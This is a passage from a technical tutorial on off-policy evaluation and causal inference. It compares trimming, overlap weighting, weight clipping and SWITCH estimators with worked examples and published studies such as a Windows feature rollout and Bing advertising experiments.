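When the evaluator has to estimate the propensities, chance affects which cases trimming keeps. Suppose the evaluator in the running example estimates them from how often the old policy acted on each type of case, then applies the 0.1 rule. A log of 1,000 records contains about 300 unclear cases, and in nearly half of such logs the old policy will have acted on fewer than a tenth of them. The rule then drops every unclear case, and the candidate's expected lead rises from 0.3 points to 5 points. This example is extreme, and most real data have a smoother spread of propensities, but chance still moves some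 cases in and out of the sample.

Crump and colleagues handle this by changing the target of their confidence interval to the average effect in the sample actually selected, even if a different sample would have been optimal. They avoid targeting the fixed population between the true cut-offs because, if the propensity function can have any shape, no estimator of that population's average effect can achieve the usual precision, where the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The smallest achievable variance includes the squared derivative of the inclusion weight with respect to the propensity, and a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite derivative at the jump.

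Yang and Ding replace the jump with a slope. For cut-offs α₁ and α₂, each case gets the weight

ω_ε(x) = Φ_ε(e(x) − α₁) · Φ_ε(α₂ − e(x)),

where Φ_ε is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean zero and a spread set by ε. The weight is close to 1 well inside the interval, close to 0 well outside it, and changes gradually near each cut-off. As ε shrinks, the result approaches ordinary trimming.

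Yang and Ding prove that, with a parametric propensity model such as logistic regression, the smoothed estimator behaves in large samples like an average of independent terms, so the bootstrap works. The analyst resamples the log many times, re-estimates the propensities and weights each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty, including uncertainty about which cases belong in the population. A small ε keeps the smoothed population close to the trimmed one but increases the variance, so Yang and Ding recommend trying several values.

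In their simulations with 500 records, smoothing lowered the variance by at most about 6% compared with ordinary trimming. The propensity model mattered much more. Both versions were nearly unbiased when it was correct, but in the worst case with a wrong model, every estimate was close to 9 when the true effect was about 6. A doubly robust estimator can normally rely on a correct reward model if the propensity model is wrong. Here some bias remained even then, because the propensity model also determines the population, and a correct reward model can't make up for selecting the wrong cases.

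Smoothing also requires that few cases lie exactly on a cut-off. In the example, the unclear cases would get a weight of one half however small ε was, and the comparison would be 0.760 against 0.738, which matches neither trimmed population. It is simpler to move the cut-off into the gap between the propensities of the rare and unclear cases, say to 0.05.

### A test against an experiment

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses data from a Windows feature that Microsoft released in two ways at once, which allowed a direct test of trimming. In one sample of 435,170 devices, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6%. In another sample of 445,286 devices, users could switch it on themselves, and did so on 4.5% of devices. Both samples cover the same two weeks of December 2022. A method applied to the opt-in sample should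 recover the effect measured in the randomised sample.

Highly engaged users accounted for 69% of the devices that were opted in, compared with 45% of the rest. Young and Dillon estimated each device's propensity to have the feature from its specifications and patterns of use, then applied the variance-minimising rule of Crump and colleagues, which gave cut-offs of 0.026 and 0.974. The rule of thumb would have been a poor choice because it would have discarded at least 55% of the sample. The average propensity was 4.5%, so at most 45% of devices could have had a propensity of 0.1 or more.

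Trimming removed 32% of the opt-in sample, leaving 304,651 devices. It removed 8% of the devices with the feature and 33% of those without it, because almost all the poor overlap was among users who were very unlikely to opt in. Young and Dillon applied the same cut-offs to the randomised sample so that both estimates covered the same kind of device. The table shows the effect on a general measure of device performance, whose details Microsoft has masked, with standard errors in brackets.

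| Estimate | All devices | Kept by trimming | Dropped by trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, doubly robust | 0.205 (0.059) | 0.210 (0.077) | 0.165 (0.083) |
| Opt-in, simple difference | 1.208 (0.057) | 0.552 (0.061) | 0.605 (0.149) |
| Opt-in, doubly robust | 0.247 (0.061) | 0.206 (0.056) | 0.414 (0.172) |

The doubly robust estimate from the opt-in data was 0.042 too high before trimming and almost identical to the experimental estimate afterward. The initial error was smaller than one standard error, so this is only weak evidence that trimming helped. The evidence is stronger for cruder methods. Trimming removed about two-thirds of the error in the simple difference. Young and Dillon also tried linear regression, separate outcome models, inverse propensity weighting and matching. On the full sample, only the doubly robust method had a 95% interval that included the experimental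 estimate, but after trimming all five did.

The experimental effect was nearly the same before and after trimming (0.205 and 0.210), and a separate test found no sign that it varied between types of device. The difference between the full and trimmed effects, which reversed the answer in the running example, was therefore close to zero here. This makes the study a good test of whether trimming helps to estimate the trimmed effect, but not of whether a trimmed effect can substitute for the full one. An evaluator with only the opt-in data would have had no experiment to confirm that the two effects were similar.

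The benchmark also has a weakness, because the experimental figure depends partly on the same kind of adjustment that the study set out to test. Adjusting for device characteristics reduced the simple difference in the full randomised sample from 0.433 to 0.205, though adjustment should change little in a randomised sample this large. The devices that received the feature were in use for longer, by 0.077 standard deviations. That gap is about eight standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

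Trimming did not make up for a badly fitted model either. When Young and Dillon used random forests at their default settings for the propensities and outcomes, the doubly robust estimate was −94 on the full sample and still −55 after trimming, because some weights were extremely unstable.

The feature also had a targeted outcome, a yes-or-no measure it was meant to change. In the experiment, the feature reduced its probability by 43%. The best methods on the opt-in data estimated a 54% reduction, and after trimming they did barely better than the simple difference between users and non-users. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded cause influenced both who opted in and the targeted outcome. Consistent with this, the recorded characteristics hardly predicted the outcome among devices with the feature (the area under the ROC curve was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance).

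Both outcomes came from the same devices, with the same estimated propensities and cut-offs, so every coverage check gave the same result for both. Yet one estimate was right and the other was wrong by a quarter. Trimming selects contexts in which both actions are reasonably common, but it can't remove unrecorded differences between the people who chose each action.

A standard sensitivity analysis was no better at identifying the wrong estimate. This analysis calculates how much of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome a hidden variable would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The result was 1.3% for the general outcome, where the estimate was right, and about 75% for the targeted outcome, where it was wrong. The estimated effect on the targeted outcome was so large that no plausible hidden variable could explain all of it, but one could still have inflated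 it. If users chose the new version themselves, no amount of trimming gives the log the protection against hidden variables that stored random propensities provide.

### When little of the population remains

Trimming kept two-thirds of the devices in the Windows sample. Overlap is far worse in a much-studied job-training dataset that the economist Robert LaLonde first assembled in 1986. It combines 185 trainees from a programme for disadvantaged workers with 2,490 people from a general survey of American households. According to Crump and colleagues, the trainees had earned about $1,500 on average in the year before the programme, and the comparison group about $19,000.

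*Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026) reanalysed these data with a doubly robust estimator, using models to predict only records they had not been fitted to. The estimated average effect of training on later earnings depended heavily on the cut-off.

| Propensities kept | People kept | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,675 (100%) | −$1,284 | −$2,278 to −$291 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 423 (16%) | +$484 | −$1,229 to $2,196 |
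| 0.10 to 0.90 | 300 (11%) | −$27 | −$2,214 to $2,161 |

The untrimmed estimate averages over a population made up mostly of people who resembled none of the trainees. Its interval is the narrowest and lies entirely below zero, but this apparently clear evidence that training reduced earnings depends on extrapolation from the models. Both trimmed intervals include zero, and the difference between the two trimmed estimates is well within their uncertainty. As Karim notes, the intervals also leave out uncertainty about the selection itself.

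Karim warns against judging these figures by the result of the original experiment, in which training raised earnings by about $1,800, because that experiment studied disadvantaged workers who qualified for the programme, while the table starts with a population of mostly ordinary households. Trimming that population to 11% or 16% of its size creates a third group, and the effect of training in that group need not match the effect in either of the others.

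The cut-off also depends on the propensity model. Using logistic regression on these data, Crump and colleagues obtained an optimal α of 0.066 and kept 312 people. Young and Dillon applied the same procedure with tuned machine-learning models and obtained 0.109. Two analysts could therefore apply the same rule to the same records and report effects for different groups of people. For this reason, a trimmed estimate should come with a description of who remains as well as the cut-off.

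## What do overlap weights estimate?

Trimming either keeps a case in full or drops it, so a small change in the cut-off can change the estimate. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014) compared the 2009 health spending of white and Hispanic adults in the United States, adjusting for 29 characteristics. The propensity was the probability of being white given those characteristics. Using inverse propensity weighting, they estimated a gap in annual spending of $512. Dropping people with propensities outside 0.01 to 0.99 lowered the estimate to $446, but narrowing the range to 0.05 to 0.95 raised it to $1,247.

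Overlap weighting has no cut-off. A record's weight falls smoothly towards zero as the old policy's probability of taking the logged action approaches one. On the spending data, this gave a gap of $1,292 with a standard error of $161, compared with $359 for inverse propensity weighting. As with trimming, the extra precision comes from estimating a different quantity.

### Two actions

With two actions, overlap weighting weights each record by the old policy's probability of taking the other action. If e(x) is the probability that the system acts given x, a record where it acted has weight 1 − e(x), and a record where it referred the case has weight e(x). The estimated effect of acting is the weighted average reward when the system acted minus the weighted average reward when it referred the case.

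The two groups then have the same mix of contexts. In context x, a share e(x) of records have weight 1 − e(x) and a share 1 − e(x) have weight e(x), so each group contributes e(x)(1 − e(x)). The estimand is

τ_h = E[h(x) τ(x)] / E[h(x)], with h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)),

where τ(x) is the mean reward of acting minus that of referring. The function h is 0.25 when the old policy chose evenly, 0.09 when it took one action a tenth of the time, and zero when it always did the same thing. Li and colleagues point out that other methods differ only in h. Setting h = 1 everywhere gives inverse propensity weighting, and setting it to 1 between two cut-offs and 0 outside them gives trimming. Any of these choices makes the two groups comparable, so the choice of h is a choice of population.

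In 1,000 records of the running example, 300 routine cases were handled automatically and 300 went to a person. Each of these cases has weight 0.5, so each group's weights total 150. Among the unclear cases, the 30 automatic actions have weight 0.9 each and the 270 referrals have weight 0.1 each, so each group's weights total 27. The 100 rare cases have weight zero. The weighted population is therefore 85% routine and 15% unclear, and acting raises its success rate by 6.9 points. Over all cases, acting lowers the success rate by 3 points, from 0.70 to 0.67.

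The old policy mixes both actions, so deciding whether to release the candidate requires comparing the values of the two policies in the same population. Overlap weights give 0.769 for the candidate and 0.741 for the old policy, a lead of 2.9 points for the candidate. Trimming gives it a lead of 0.3 points, but the candidate is actually 5.7 points worse than the old policy.

### Minimum variance

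Li and colleagues show that, in large samples, the noise in the rewards adds a variance of

(1/n) · E[ h(x)² ( σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x)) ) ] / E[h(x)]²

to the estimated effect, where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the reward under each action. If the noise is equal everywhere, the inner bracket becomes σ²/[e(x)(1 − e(x))], which is the measure of difficulty that Crump and colleagues used to choose their cut-offs. The estimate is in effect an average of separate estimates, one for each context, and the most precise way to average independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. That gives h(x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)).

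Crump and colleagues' trimming rule solves the same problem with h restricted to 0 or 1, so overlap weights never have a higher variance under the same assumption. In the example, their variance is 5.65σ²/n, compared with 6.67σ²/n for the best trimmed population, which contains only routine cases.

The equal-noise assumption is false in the example, because an outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.16 for acting on routine cases, 0.24 for acting on unclear ones and 0.21 for referring. Weights based on these variances would raise the share of routine cases from 85% to 88% but lower the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. Li and colleagues accept this kind of loss so that the weights depend only on propensities and an analyst can fix them before looking at any outcome. They also leave out a second source of variance, the chance variation in which contexts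 enter the log, because reducing it would require a model of the rewards.

They also calculated how much overlap weights reduce variance under several distributions of a single context variable. When the two groups' means were two standard deviations apart, inverse propensity weighting had 11.8 times the variance of a plain difference in means. Trimming at 0.1 reduced this to 2.9 times, and overlap weighting reduced it to 2.2. In another case, the means were one standard deviation apart and one group was twenty times as large as the other, which pushed most propensities towards one end of their range. Trimming then increased the variance from 2.5 times under inverse propensity weighting to 3.3, while overlap weighting reduced it to 1.06.

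### Exact balance

Overlap weights have another property when the propensities come from a logistic regression. Let zᵢ be 1 if the system acted on record i and 0 if it referred the case, and let êᵢ be the fitted propensity. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients so that, for every variable xₖ in the model,

Σᵢ (zᵢ − êᵢ) xᵢₖ = 0.

Since zᵢ − êᵢ = zᵢ(1 − êᵢ) − (1 − zᵢ)êᵢ, this is the same as

Σᵢ zᵢ(1 − êᵢ) xᵢₖ = Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ) êᵢ xᵢₖ.

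The left side is the overlap-weighted total of the variable among the cases the system acted on, and the right side is the same total among the cases it referred. Because the model includes an intercept, the two groups' total weights are also equal, so their weighted means match exactly in every log.

Inverse propensity weights did very badly on this count in the comparison of white and Asian adults in the spending data. One Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 had 32% of the total weight of 1,522 people. After weighting, the two groups' average body mass index differed by more than 74 standard errors, a larger difference than with no weighting. With overlap weights, no person had more than 0.08% of the weight, and the two groups' means matched on all 29 characteristics.

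Analysts often check a propensity model by comparing the weighted means of the two groups. With overlap weights from a logistic regression, those means match exactly for every variable in the model, even if the model is wrong. The check is therefore informative only for variables, squares and interactions that the model leaves out.

### From two actions to a policy

*Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (2018) extends these weights to more than two actions. The generalised weights use

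h(x) = 1 / Σₐ [1/π₀(a|x)],

which is proportional to the harmonic mean of the propensities. With two actions this is e(x)(1 − e(x)) again. With many actions it is too strict for evaluating a policy, because one action that the old policy never took in some context reduces that context's weight to zero, even if the candidate would never take it either. A recommender with a large catalogue might have no contexts left.

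For a single candidate, only the actions it would take matter. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, gives an expression that covers this case. Suppose we measure a policy π against a reference ρ in a population weighted by h, with h scaled so that E[h] = 1. The noise variance per record of an efficient estimator is then

E[ h(x)² Σₐ σ²(a,x) (π(a|x) − ρ(a|x))² / π₀(a|x) ].

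The derivation that follows starts from this expression, but its results are not taken from Kallus's article. To estimate the candidate's own value, set ρ to zero and write v(x) for the remaining sum, Σₐ σ²(a,x) π(a|x)²/π₀(a|x). The task is to minimise E[h²v] subject to E[h] = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 = (E[ h√v · 1/√v ])² ≤ E[h²v] · E[1/v],

so the variance is at least 1/E[1/v], and it reaches this minimum when h is proportional to 1/v. With equal noise this means

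h(x) ∝ 1 / Σₐ [π(a|x)²/π₀(a|x)] = 1 / (1 + χ²(x)), where χ²(x) = Σₐ (π(a|x) − π₀(a|x))² / π₀(a|x).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the candidate's choices in a context differ from the old policy's. It is zero if the two policies choose identically, grows as the candidate favours actions the old policy rarely took, and is infinite if the candidate might take an action the old policy never took. For the candidate that always acts, χ² is 1 on routine cases, 9 on unclear ones and infinite on rare ones, so h is 0.5, 0.1 and 0 respectively.

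If the candidate acted on only 1% of rare cases and referred the rest, χ² would still be infinite and overlap weights would drop all rare cases, even though the log covers 99% of the candidate's decisions on them. Self-normalised IPS would keep those cases at 99% of their weight. The sum for χ² must include every action the candidate might take, because an evaluator who included only logged actions would miss the infinite term. The effective sample size misses unlogged actions for the same reason.

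### Averaging the records that agree

The result is simplest when the candidate always takes the same action in a given context. Then Σₐ π²/π₀ is 1 divided by the old policy's probability of that action, so h equals that probability. A record whose logged action matches the candidate's has an importance weight of 1 divided by the same probability, so multiplying by h gives it a weight of 1. All other records have weight 0. The minimum-variance estimate is therefore the average reward of the matching records.

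In the example, the overlap-weighted estimate is the success rate of all automatic actions, 258 out of 330, or 0.782, which is the crude 78% from the beginning. It is wrong by 11 percentage points as an estimate of the candidate's value over all cases. For a population that is 91% routine and 9% unclear cases, however, it estimates the candidate's value without bias and more precisely than any other weighting. Its noise variance is 3.03σ² per record, compared with 5.19σ² after trimming the rare cases.

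Agreement averaging is dangerous for ranking policies because it evaluates each candidate on a different population. A second candidate, which acts on routine cases and refers everything else, has a true value of 0.76, nine points above the always-acting candidate. It agrees with the log on 300 automatic actions and 370 referrals, with 499 successes between them, so its agreement average is 0.745. The always-acting candidate's agreement average is almost four points higher, so this method ranks the worse policy first.

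The method is safe in one situation, when the old policy chose uniformly at random. That policy's probability of matching the candidate is then the same in every context, so h is constant and the agreement average estimates the candidate's value over all cases.

To compare several candidates on one population, the weights must not depend on the candidate. Kallus looks for weights that minimise the variance for whichever policy is hardest to evaluate, measured against the best choice of reference. With two actions and equal noise the best reference is a coin toss, and the weights are again e(x)(1 − e(x)). (Kallus wants them for learning a policy, where under some conditions a change of population leaves the best policy unchanged.)

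### Weights for the difference between two policies

A release decision depends on the new policy's value minus the old one's, so it might seem best to minimise the variance of that difference directly. Setting ρ = π₀ in Kallus's expression gives v(x) = σ²χ²(x) and therefore h(x) ∝ 1/χ²(x). For a candidate that always acts, this is

h(x) ∝ e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

The weight now grows without limit as e(x) approaches 1, where the old policy also almost always acted. The difference in these contexts is easy to estimate because it is almost certainly close to zero.

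Suppose the old policy had acted 99% of the time on a tenth of the routine cases and, as before, half the time on the others. That tenth is 6% of all cases but would make up 91% of the weighted population, and the candidate's estimated lead would fall to half a point. The estimate would be extremely precise, but it would mainly describe cases in which releasing the candidate changes one decision in a hundred.

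The table compares the weightings in the original example. The noise variance is for the difference between the policies, per record and in units of σ². Differences are calculated before rounding.

| Weighting | Routine / unclear / rare | Candidate | Old policy | Difference | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all cases) | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.670 | 0.727 | −0.057 | infinite |
| Trimming rare cases | 67% / 33% / 0 | 0.733 | 0.730 | +0.003 | 4.07 |
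| Overlap weights | 85% / 15% / 0 | 0.769 | 0.741 | +0.029 | 1.90 |
| Best for the candidate's value | 91% / 9% / 0 | 0.782 | 0.745 | +0.037 | 1.63 |
| Best for the difference | 95% / 5% / 0 | 0.789 | 0.747 | +0.043 | 1.58 |

Each row's estimate is more precise than the one above it but further from the true difference. This is partly because the candidate policy in this example does worst where the log has the least data. But designers will tend to produce such logs when they keep an old policy from taking actions they expect to fail.

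### Simulation comparisons

*Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas, 2020) compared the methods on simulated studies of 2,000 people, with 1,000 datasets for each setting. The treatment effect depended on the propensity, so each method had a different target. The effect was about 1.66 for people equally likely to receive either treatment and fell to about 0.7 for those almost certain to receive one of them. The table shows two designs with poor overlap and a correct propensity model. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, compares each estimate with the effect in the whole population instead of the method's own target.

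| Design and method | Own target | Error against own target | 95% interval coverage | Error against whole-population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: inverse propensity weighting | 1.17 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.53 |
| First: trimming at 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.087 | 94% | 0.24 |
| First: overlap weights | 1.38 | 0.063 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Second: inverse propensity weighting | 1.10 | 0.19 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Second: trimming at 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.079 | 94% | 0.31 |
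| Second: overlap weights | 1.38 | 0.070 | 95% | 0.29 |

Measured by root mean square error, overlap weighting was the most accurate method for its own target in both designs, and trimming was nearly as accurate. As an estimate of the whole-population effect, overlap weighting was more accurate than inverse propensity weighting in the first design and less accurate in the second. In both designs, its estimates were typically more than three standard errors away from the whole-population effect, so an interval that covers its own target 95% of the time would rarely include that effect.

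None of the methods corrected for a missing strong confounder. When Zhou and colleagues left one out of the propensity model in the first design, the estimates were too high by 40% with inverse propensity weighting, 29% with trimming and 32% with overlap weights. The inverse propensity intervals included their target 42% of the time, only because they were so wide, while the intervals from trimming and overlap weights almost never did. Because the propensity model was a logistic regression, the overlap-weighted means of all the variables it included would have matched exactly between the two treatment groups, even with the confounder missing.

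The same authors used the methods to estimate the effect of smoking on birth weight among 157,988 first-time Black mothers in North Carolina. Few of the mothers were likely to smoke, so trimming at 0.1 removed 83% of them and increased the standard error. The estimated loss of birth weight was 118 grams with inverse propensity weighting (standard error 7.2), 154 grams with trimming (10.6) and 130 grams with overlap weights (6.4). These estimates are for different groups of mothers, so the differences between them don't show that any estimate is wrong.

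Analysts can also use overlap weights without intending to. If the evaluator in the running example fits an ordinary linear regression of success on the action, with a separate intercept for each type of case, the coefficient on acting tends to +0.069. This is the overlap-weighted effect, but the output doesn't label it that way. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (Naimi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flexible version of this regression. It predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the context, then regresses the outcome errors on the treatment errors. In the paper's tests with 500 people per dataset, raising the share of propensities below 0.05 or above 0.95 from 2% to 30% increased this method's error only from 0.10 to 0.14, while a doubly robust estimator's error rose from 0.12 to 0.46.

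As Naimi and colleagues acknowledge, the treatment in those simulations had the same effect on everybody. The average effect was therefore the same in every population, and the method could gain precision without changing the effect it estimated. When effects vary, the method's target differs from the average effect by the covariance between the weights and the effects. In the running example that covariance is 0.099, which is the full difference between the average effect of −0.03 and the method's target of +0.069.

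Combining overlap weights with a reward model can improve precision further. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, describe the combination as consistent if either the propensity model or the reward model is correct. But when effects vary, a wrong propensity model defines the wrong population, and a correct reward model can't fix that. The same limit applies to trimming on estimated propensities.

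### The dispute over the overlap population

Crump and colleagues derived the same weights in 2006, but saw the resulting population only as a way to cope with poor overlap. Li and colleagues argue that this population is often of interest in itself. In medicine, a propensity near one half suggests that doctors are divided about the best treatment for a patient, and a comparison is most useful for such patients. Lu and colleagues add that randomised trials also recruit these patients, since it would be unethical to randomise someone whose best treatment is already known.

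Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, make the stronger claim that effects on people who would never receive a treatment have little or no value. Their example is a study of breastfeeding that includes mothers who are medically unable to breastfeed. The effect of breastfeeding on their babies is irrelevant because no decision depends on it.

This is persuasive as long as future decisions leave the clear-cut cases alone. A candidate that always acts would also act on the rare cases, which the old policy always referred, and the effect there determines whether the release is a mistake. The old policy's designers may well have used good judgement in always referring those cases, but that makes a candidate that does the opposite more worrying and doesn't justify leaving the cases out.

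The argument also assumes that propensities reflect somebody's uncertainty about what is best. That is probably true when doctors split evenly over a treatment, but an automated system may split routine cases evenly because an engineer set up an experiment or because staff could handle only half of them. A propensity of 0.5 is then useful for estimation but is not evidence that the choice is close.

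The overlap population has a further drawback when the old policy seldom acts. If e(x) is small everywhere, then e(x)(1 − e(x)) is close to e(x), so the population resembles the cases on which the old policy acted. Li and colleagues note this as a convenient special case, in which the estimate approximates the effect of a treatment on the treated. But for a candidate that acts more often, the cases that matter are those the old policy referred instead of acting on.

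Lu and colleagues argue that the analyst can describe the population defined by e(x)(1 − e(x)) by publishing a table of its weighted characteristics, as a trial does for its participants, before seeing any outcomes. They are replying to some critics' objection that nobody can say who belongs to that population. In the example, the table would have one row per type of case, with 85%, 15% and 0% next to the original 60%, 30% and 10%, and a reader would notice the missing rare cases at once. The table would be less reliable with hundreds of context variables, because averages can look ordinary even when a particular combination of characteristics has disappeared. Advocates of overlap weights make a similar complaint about trimming, which *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* criticises because its target population is often ambiguous.

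Others keep the original estimand and look for the method that estimates it best. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues, 2026) compares matching, inverse propensity weighting, a direct method and a doubly robust method on yes-or-no outcomes, but does not test overlap weights. It measures overlap as the area shared by the two groups' propensity distributions, where 100% means that the distributions are identical. At 50% or less, all four methods estimated the whole-population effect poorly, even though the propensity and outcome models included the right variables. A release decision should aim to keep the original question, but these results suggest that it may not be possible to answer it from the log.

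Recent guidance is to choose the population before the analysis. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, recommend naming one primary estimand and reporting others as supplements. The choice depends on whether the gaps in coverage arose by chance in one sample or are built into how people receive the treatment. Lu and colleagues recommend overlap weighting when coverage is partial and the question concerns people who could plausibly receive either treatment.

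Lu and colleagues also suggest running overlap weighting as a second analysis alongside inverse propensity weighting, since a large gap between the two results can indicate poor coverage or effects that vary. In the example, self-normalised IPS estimates the effect of acting at +0.033, and overlap weighting estimates it at +0.069. With a long enough log, the evaluator could infer from this gap that acting works better on routine cases than on unclear ones. But neither estimate uses any outcome of acting on a rare case, so if acting had been equally beneficial on routine and unclear cases, the two would have agreed however badly it turned out on the rare ones.

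## What does capping large weights do instead?

Trimming and overlap weighting gain precision by changing the population. Clipping keeps every context and still aims at the candidate's value over all cases, V(π), but accepts some bias. It caps each importance weight at a chosen maximum M:

V̂_clip = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, M) rᵢ.

If an action's weight is above M, the cap counts only Mπ₀(a|x) of its probability instead of π(a|x). If the old policy never took the action, the estimate counts none of it. One formula covers both shortfalls:

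E[V̂_clip] − V(π) = −E[ Σₐ max(0, π(a|x) − Mπ₀(a|x)) μ(a,x) ].

In the running example, a cap of 5 halves the weight of the unclear cases and leaves the weight of the routine cases unchanged. The estimate then tends to 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.03 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.57, while plain IPS tends to 0.66 and the true value is 0.67. The cap causes 0.09 of the 0.10 shortfall, and the rare cases cause the other 0.01. A higher cap would reduce the 0.09 but not the 0.01, because Mπ₀ is zero for every cap M when the old policy never took the action.

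| Cap | Success estimate tends to | Failure estimate tends to | Typical error (success), 100 records | Typical error (success), 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.153 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.139 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| True value | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |

A cap of 5 lowers the typical error only if the log has fewer than about 125 records. In longer logs the noise is already small, but the cap's bias stays the same, so an evaluator who caps weights should raise the cap as the log grows.

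Clipping also pulls down the estimate of anything that can't be negative, including failures. With a cap of 5, the estimated failure rate is 0.18, little more than half the true rate and well below the old policy's 0.273. In an audit of harm, the cap adds to the underestimate that missing support already causes.

The bias from capping also differs between candidate policies. A policy that acts on routine cases and refers the rest has no weight above 2, so a cap of 5 leaves its estimate at the correct 0.76. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that when a system learns a policy from estimates with capped weights, the cap may push it to copy the logging policy.

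### Two sources of uncertainty

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, use a harsher version that sets weights above M to zero. The discarded part of the candidate's value is then easy to bound. Let Ȳ be the expected value of the clipped estimate and W̄ the average remaining weight. The discarded decisions make up a share 1 − W̄ of everything the candidate would do, and each earns between 0 and 1, so

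Ȳ ≤ V(π) ≤ Ȳ + (1 − W̄).

This holds even without full support. In the example, a threshold just above 10 discards nothing from the log, so Ȳ is 0.66, W̄ is 0.9 and the candidate's value lies between 0.66 and 0.76. Counting failures instead of successes gives 0.24 to 0.34, which is the same range subtracted from 1, so the answer no longer depends on how the evaluator codes the outcome. The old policy's value of 0.727 lies between 0.66 and 0.76, so these bounds don't show which policy is better.

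The evaluator has to estimate Ȳ and W̄ from the log. Bottou and colleagues use an outer confidence interval for the sampling error in Ȳ and an inner interval for the discarded decisions, which includes a margin for the error in W̄. With 95% confidence for each, the combined interval in the example typically runs from 0.57 to 0.97 with 1,000 records and from 0.65 to 0.78 with 100,000. More data narrows it towards 0.66 to 0.76 but no further. Averaging over more records shrinks the outer interval towards zero, but the inner one keeps a width of 0.1 because further records from the same old policy still contain no automatic action on a rare case.

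The operator should therefore collect more data in the same way if the outer interval is wide, but it is better to change how the system explores if the inner one is wide. Lowering the threshold to 5 in the example would also widen the range to 0.48–0.88, because it would discard the unclear cases even though the log contains evidence about them.

Bottou and colleagues got good results by setting M to the fifth-largest weight in the log, though they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing M before seeing the data. The rule would work badly in the example because about thirty records share the largest weight of 10, and it would drop them all.

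They tested the method on Microsoft's Bing search engine by randomly varying the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position. The random multiplier averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. From 22 million result pages, they estimated how other settings would have changed the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue. A separate slice of traffic ran with minimum scores about 18% lower, well inside the range explored, and its results closely matched the estimates. The inner intervals grew sharply outside that range, as they should.

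### Using the reward model where weights are large

Discarded records leave a hole that a reward model could fill. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, propose an estimator called SWITCH that uses IPS for actions with weights up to M and the direct method for the rest:

V̂_SWITCH = (1/n) Σᵢ { wᵢ rᵢ 1(wᵢ ≤ M) + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) μ̂(a,xᵢ) 1(w(xᵢ,a) > M) }.

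Here w(x,a) is the weight that action a would have in context x, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With M = 0 this is the direct method, and with full support it becomes IPS as M grows. A variant, SWITCH-DR, uses the doubly robust estimator in place of IPS. (Wang and colleagues call the version of Bottou and colleagues "trimmed IPS", although it keeps the original estimand.)

The bias of SWITCH is the reward model's average error on the actions handed to it. To choose the threshold M, Wang and colleagues add the estimated variance to the square of the largest possible bias and take the value with the smallest total. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible bias is the share of the candidate's decisions handed to the model. In the example, that share is 0.4 for a threshold of 5 and 0.1 for a threshold of 10. If the model predicts 0.6 for both unclear and rare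 cases, the rule would hand the unclear cases to the model only if the log had fewer than about a dozen records.

Wang and colleagues prove that, without a reward model that converges to the truth, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor when contexts rarely repeat. SWITCH's worst-case error is also within a constant factor of the best possible, even with a bad reward model, because their rule assumes the worst about the model. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) extends the analysis to problems with no context, where SWITCH is again optimal up to a constant and becomes plain importance weighting once the log is long enough.

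In experiments on ten public classification datasets, Wang and colleagues treated labels as actions and repeated each test 500 times. SWITCH-DR had lower errors across the datasets than IPS, the direct method, the doubly robust estimator and two forms of clipped IPS, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Its advantage grew when the rewards were noisier. The automatically chosen threshold did nearly as well as one chosen with knowledge of the true value.

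However, the simulated logging policy gave every label some chance of being chosen, so these experiments tested thin coverage rather than missing support. When support is missing, an unlogged action has an infinite weight, so SWITCH uses the reward model for it at every threshold. SWITCH then depends on the model's predictions for these rare cases, as the doubly robust estimator does.

### Shrinking the weights

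Large weights remain a problem for the doubly robust estimator even when the reward model is good, because rewards still vary around a perfect prediction and the weights multiply that variation. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that the variance in a given context grows in proportion to one divided by the propensity.

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, replace each weight w in the doubly robust correction with a smaller weight ŵ. If the original propensities are right and support is full, the resulting bias is

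| E[ (ŵ − w)(r − μ̂) ] |,

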